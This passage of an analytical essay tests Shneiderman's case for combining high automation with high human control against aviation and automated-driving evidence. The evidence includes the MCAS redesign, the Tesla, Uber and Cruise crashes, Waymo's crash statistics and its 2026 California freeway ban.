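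But the scale does not measure how much control authority a system has or how often it repeats a command. When Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, the system's authority more than quadrupled while its level of automation stayed the same. Shneiderman's second axis could reflect the change if the person scoring the system counted control authority.

### What the redesign changed

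The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months. MCAS remained, with these changes:

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two; no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One for each high-angle event |
| Authority | Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | Pilots can always counter it with the column |
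| Sensor-disagreement alert | Worked only with an optional display | Standard |
| Training | No mention of MCAS | Simulator practice, including the effects of a faulty sensor |

A further monitor in the flight computer blocks faulty trim commands.

The new limits on MCAS's authority are the best evidence here for Shneiderman's view. MCAS still acts without permission, so its level on the older scale has hardly changed, but the pilots have far more control over the result. The alert and the training also make pilots more likely to understand what is happening. The second sensor instead makes false activations less likely, which would be valuable even if the pilots could do nothing about them. Boeing did gain some of the added human control by reducing automation, since MCAS now acts only once and stays off when the sensors disagree.

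### When the pilot should not prevail

Curran and colleagues argue that the redesign gives the pilot too much priority. They built computer models of both versions of MCAS from public information and tested them in a flight simulator with a simulated pilot. In one set of tests, they fed MCAS false readings from a single sensor. With the original version, the pilot had to react within 2.8 seconds to save the aircraft. With the redesigned version, the aircraft survived all of these tests.

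They then simulated a pilot error in which the pilot pulls the nose up to 50 degrees and stalls the aircraft. The pilot could recover after a delay of up to 5.6 seconds with the original MCAS, but only up to 3.9 seconds with the redesigned version, which could activate only once. FAA training material describes reaction times of 4 seconds as common, so the difference could matter. The team proposes software that would estimate the angle of attack from other instruments and discard any sensor reading that did not match, so that MCAS could safely activate more than once. In the simulations, this version withstood the sensor faults and restored the 5.6-second limit.

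The exact times are weak evidence about real flights, because an airliner would almost never climb at 50 degrees and the simulated pilot corrected the trim with the hand-turned wheel instead of the much easier thumb switches. The paper also says that the original MCAS had no cutoff switch, although both the Jakarta-bound crew and the Ethiopian crew used one. Its general point is still sound, because a rule that the pilot can always override the automation gives no protection when the pilot is wrong.

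In 2009, for example, the crew of Air France flight 447 faced a series of confusing failure messages, and a pilot's nose-up inputs held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the Atlantic. The Airbus had automatic stall protection that might have overruled the pilots, but the icing of the airspeed sensors that led to the confusing messages had also disabled that protection. Software that decides between pilot and machine therefore needs evidence that does not come from the failed sensors, and Curran and colleagues are trying to provide it.

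## What the record of automated cars shows

Cars are a harder test of Shneiderman's argument than airliners, because most people who supervise automated cars have no special training, and some cars now drive with nobody at the wheel.

On Shneiderman's chart, cars of 1980 have modest automation and high human control, while self-driving cars of 2020 have high automation and too little human control. He wanted designers to achieve high levels of both by 2040, working one task at a time. Anti-lock brakes can work on their own, cruise control and parking assistance leave the driver in charge, and collision avoidance slows a car that is closing on the one ahead. As these features improved, drivers would have less to do and regional centres would take over more supervision. Their staff would work rather like air traffic controllers, managing the flow of thousands of cars, tracking near misses and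 changing road speeds to suit the weather.

Shneiderman doubted that cars would let their passengers read or sleep within the next decade. He thought that special cases such as snow-covered roads, vandalism, construction zones and directions from the police called for a human-centred approach.

Shneiderman plots the self-driving cars of 2020 as a single point, which covers two different kinds of car. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, has a steering wheel and pedals and can take over at any moment, but a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot. If human control is inadequate in both, the reasons differ, and the remedies may too.

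### The case for removing the driver

Hod Lipson, a mechanical engineer at Columbia University, and the technology writer Melba Kurman take the opposite view, that the real danger is sharing the driving. In *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, a book extract in the magazine Nautilus, they argue that when two parties share a critical task, each may assume the other will deal with trouble, a problem they call split responsibility. They accept that surgeons work well with robotic arms, but say such partnerships need clear and constant roles, and carmakers were proposing roles that would change mid-journey. Driving is also tedious, so people are glad to hand it over.

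Their best evidence comes from Google. In autumn 2012 the company let several employees use automated Lexuses for the freeway part of their commute. It told them to watch the road all the time and filmed them. One turned around to look for a phone charger on the back seat, and others relaxed. In October 2015 Google announced that it would develop only cars that needed no human intervention. It suspected that keeping bored people attentive was about as hard as getting a car to drive itself. The project later became Waymo.

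Lipson and Kurman also cite an experiment at Virginia Tech, in which 12 drivers aged 25 to 34 spent about three hours on a test track in cars that could stay in lane and control their own speed. With the lane-keeping on, seven of them watched a DVD at some point and three read. Drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers estimated that the drivers looked away for more than two seconds 3,325 times, or roughly once every 40 seconds for each driver.

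The researchers deliberately tempted the 12 participants with distractions. They supplied reading material and entertainment, and a member of the team sat in the car watching a film. Some participants resisted. Because the distractions were planned, the study shows how readily people give in to them, but not how often they do so on public roads.

Both tests show that people supervise badly, but that alone doesn't make it safe to remove them. The software also has to be good enough to drive without them, and in 2012 Google itself told its employees that the technology was at an early stage.

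### The handover at level 3

SAE level 3 combines the two approaches, because the person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Inagaki (2018), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, pointed out in a symposium talk that a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres during a ten-second handover. In that time the person has to make sense of traffic they have not been watching.

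Inagaki had analysed this problem with Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale. They objected that under the 2016 edition of the SAE standard, the system switches itself off some time after making the request, even if nobody has responded. They used the Sheridan–Verplank scale to design alternatives:

| Request to the driver | What happens if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| Standard: take over within a set time | The system switches off and nobody is driving |
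| Level 5: the system switches off only once the driver has taken over | The system keeps driving and tries to reach a safe state |
| Level 6: take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off, but after a refusal it keeps driving |
| Level 6.5: take over immediately | The system switches off almost at once and nobody is driving |

They ranked the level 5 request first, then level 6, the standard request and level 6.5. Some invented numbers show why. If 95 drivers in 100 respond in time, the standard request leaves five cars out of control, whereas with the level 5 request those five cars keep driving themselves and try to stop safely.

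But a car that can do this no longer fits level 3, because it doesn't depend on the person as its fallback, or level 4, because the person is still expected to respond. Inagaki concluded that level 3 as the standard defined it was not worth pursuing. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, deal with the worst of the problem by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver ignores the request.

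This is awkward for both Shneiderman and SAE. Shneiderman says the 1978 scale encouraged designers to neglect human control, but here its co-author used it to find a dangerous gap in control and a way to close it.

Monitoring the driver with a camera is also only a partial solution. Inagaki noted that at level 2 a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether their minds are wandering. At level 3, drivers have no duty to look at the road.

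### Crashes with a person supervising

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. It was a clear, dry afternoon and the car was doing 74 miles per hour, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*.

The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, so the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Brown could have seen the lorry in time to act. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that. At one point Autopilot kept running for almost six minutes without him touching the wheel. Touching the wheel would have been weak evidence of attention, since a driver can hold it without looking at the road.

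The board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system against Tesla's guidance. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention.

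Shneiderman writes that the board's report cited excessive automation and warned against automating "because we can". That phrase comes from a concurring statement by one member, Christopher Hart, rather than from the board's findings. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined the statement, so two of the four members did think that Tesla had given too little consideration to the human element. But Hart also wrote that automation could save tens of thousands of lives by eventually replacing the driver. He worried that designers had not yet found a "graceful exit" for when the automation fails or meets something unforeseen.

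Tesla later shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, but similar crashes continued. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. The NTSB again attributed the crash to both the system's limitations and a distracted driver. Canellas and Haga observed that Tesla and Uber had responded to all six deaths up to that time in much the same way, by saying that the driver knew the system was imperfect and should have paid attention. They argued that nearly 70 years of research on how people work with automation had made such crashes foreseeable, so the companies could not put all the blame on drivers.

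In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami accepted part of that argument, finding Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot had reached down for a dropped phone, and the car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. Tesla had settled with Huang's family in 2024, just before a trial.

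In the other well-known death, a professional operator was supervising the car. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its operators. Canellas and Haga report that Uber then installed new equipment to detect inattentive operators.

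Defenders of driverless cars can fairly cite these crashes as evidence that human supervision is unreliable. But the crashes are poor evidence for removing the person from those particular cars, because the software failed too, and the Uber would have hit Herzberg even if it had been empty. Each of the people in the cars could have braked, but as with MCAS, human control was low because people were unlikely to use the controls in time.

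### A crash with no driver

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

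This case supports Shneiderman better than the Tesla crashes do. Most drivers who hit someone would get out to look, or at least not move the car until they knew where the person was. The Cruise taxi had nobody on board to do either, and its software was following a rule that would be sensible after a minor bump. But we can't tell from one crash whether driverless cars hurt more people than human drivers do. We would need data from many miles of driving and an accurate count of the crashes.

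### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
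| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The improvement was smallest, at 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, which include other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of crash types that covers every company reporting to the federal database, also found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

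Waymo chose the method, so the method's assumptions matter. Waymo raised the injury rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the most recent of which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

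The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, independently reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports a safety benefit, with 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the city and on which crashes are counted. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

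The main comparison has three limits. It covers surface streets but not freeways. It includes too few miles to judge deaths separately, because at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance. The human drivers also include those who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Shneiderman could therefore object that the fair comparison is with attentive people in cars with good driver assistance, which is closer to what he proposes. Waymo cites research that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, but these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents around one-eighth of the total. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years,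 which generally have more safety features than older cars. Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury, though an assisted car in 2040 could still be much better than the ones in the study.

The result applies only to Waymo. IIHS notes that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the others' crash rates, including Tesla's. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and started offering some rides without one in January 2026.

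### Construction zones and police on the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which officers slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

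On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones. It resumed service later in the year, but the fixes were evidently not enough. After the ban, it also suspended freeway rides in other states but kept operating on surface streets. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

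Shneiderman deserves credit for anticipating this trouble in 2020, when he named both construction zones and police guidance. The ban does not contradict Waymo's safety figures, which exclude freeways. Low crash rates on city streets are weak evidence about the risk to road workers on a freeway, where speeds are higher and one mistake could kill several people.

The department's remedy supports Shneiderman's argument less. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requires better automation but not a human driver, although Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

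### What the remote staff control

Waymo has people who help its cars remotely. In an uncertain or unusual situation, a car can contact one of them for more information about its surroundings. The helper may answer a question or suggest a path, but the software does the steering and braking in traffic. The SAE standard classifies this as remote assistance rather than remote driving, so a car that receives such help can still be level 4.

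In Shneiderman's terms, this is limited human control. The helper can influence a decision that takes minutes, such as how to get round a blocked street, but can't respond in time when a child runs into the road. The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If the software misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers a request.

The passenger also has some control. A rider chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, much as someone in a lift presses a button and leaves the machinery to the computer. Shneiderman counts a lift as high in both automation and human control, so he needs a reason to rate a driverless taxi lower. One good reason is that a lift runs in a closed shaft, while a taxi shares the road with people who never chose to ride in it. Another is that firefighters can override a lift, whereas the officer on Interstate 280 had to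 swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

Waymo's managers have the most power, since they can withdraw the whole fleet from freeways. They did so twice in 2026, but only after cars had repeatedly entered work zones. The regional centres that Shneiderman proposed could act earlier, by closing a stretch of road to automated cars as soon as a crew began work there, but they would need prompt and accurate reports from road crews. If the centres' staff had to spot each closure by watching thousands of cars on screens, they would face the same monitoring problem as a Tesla driver.
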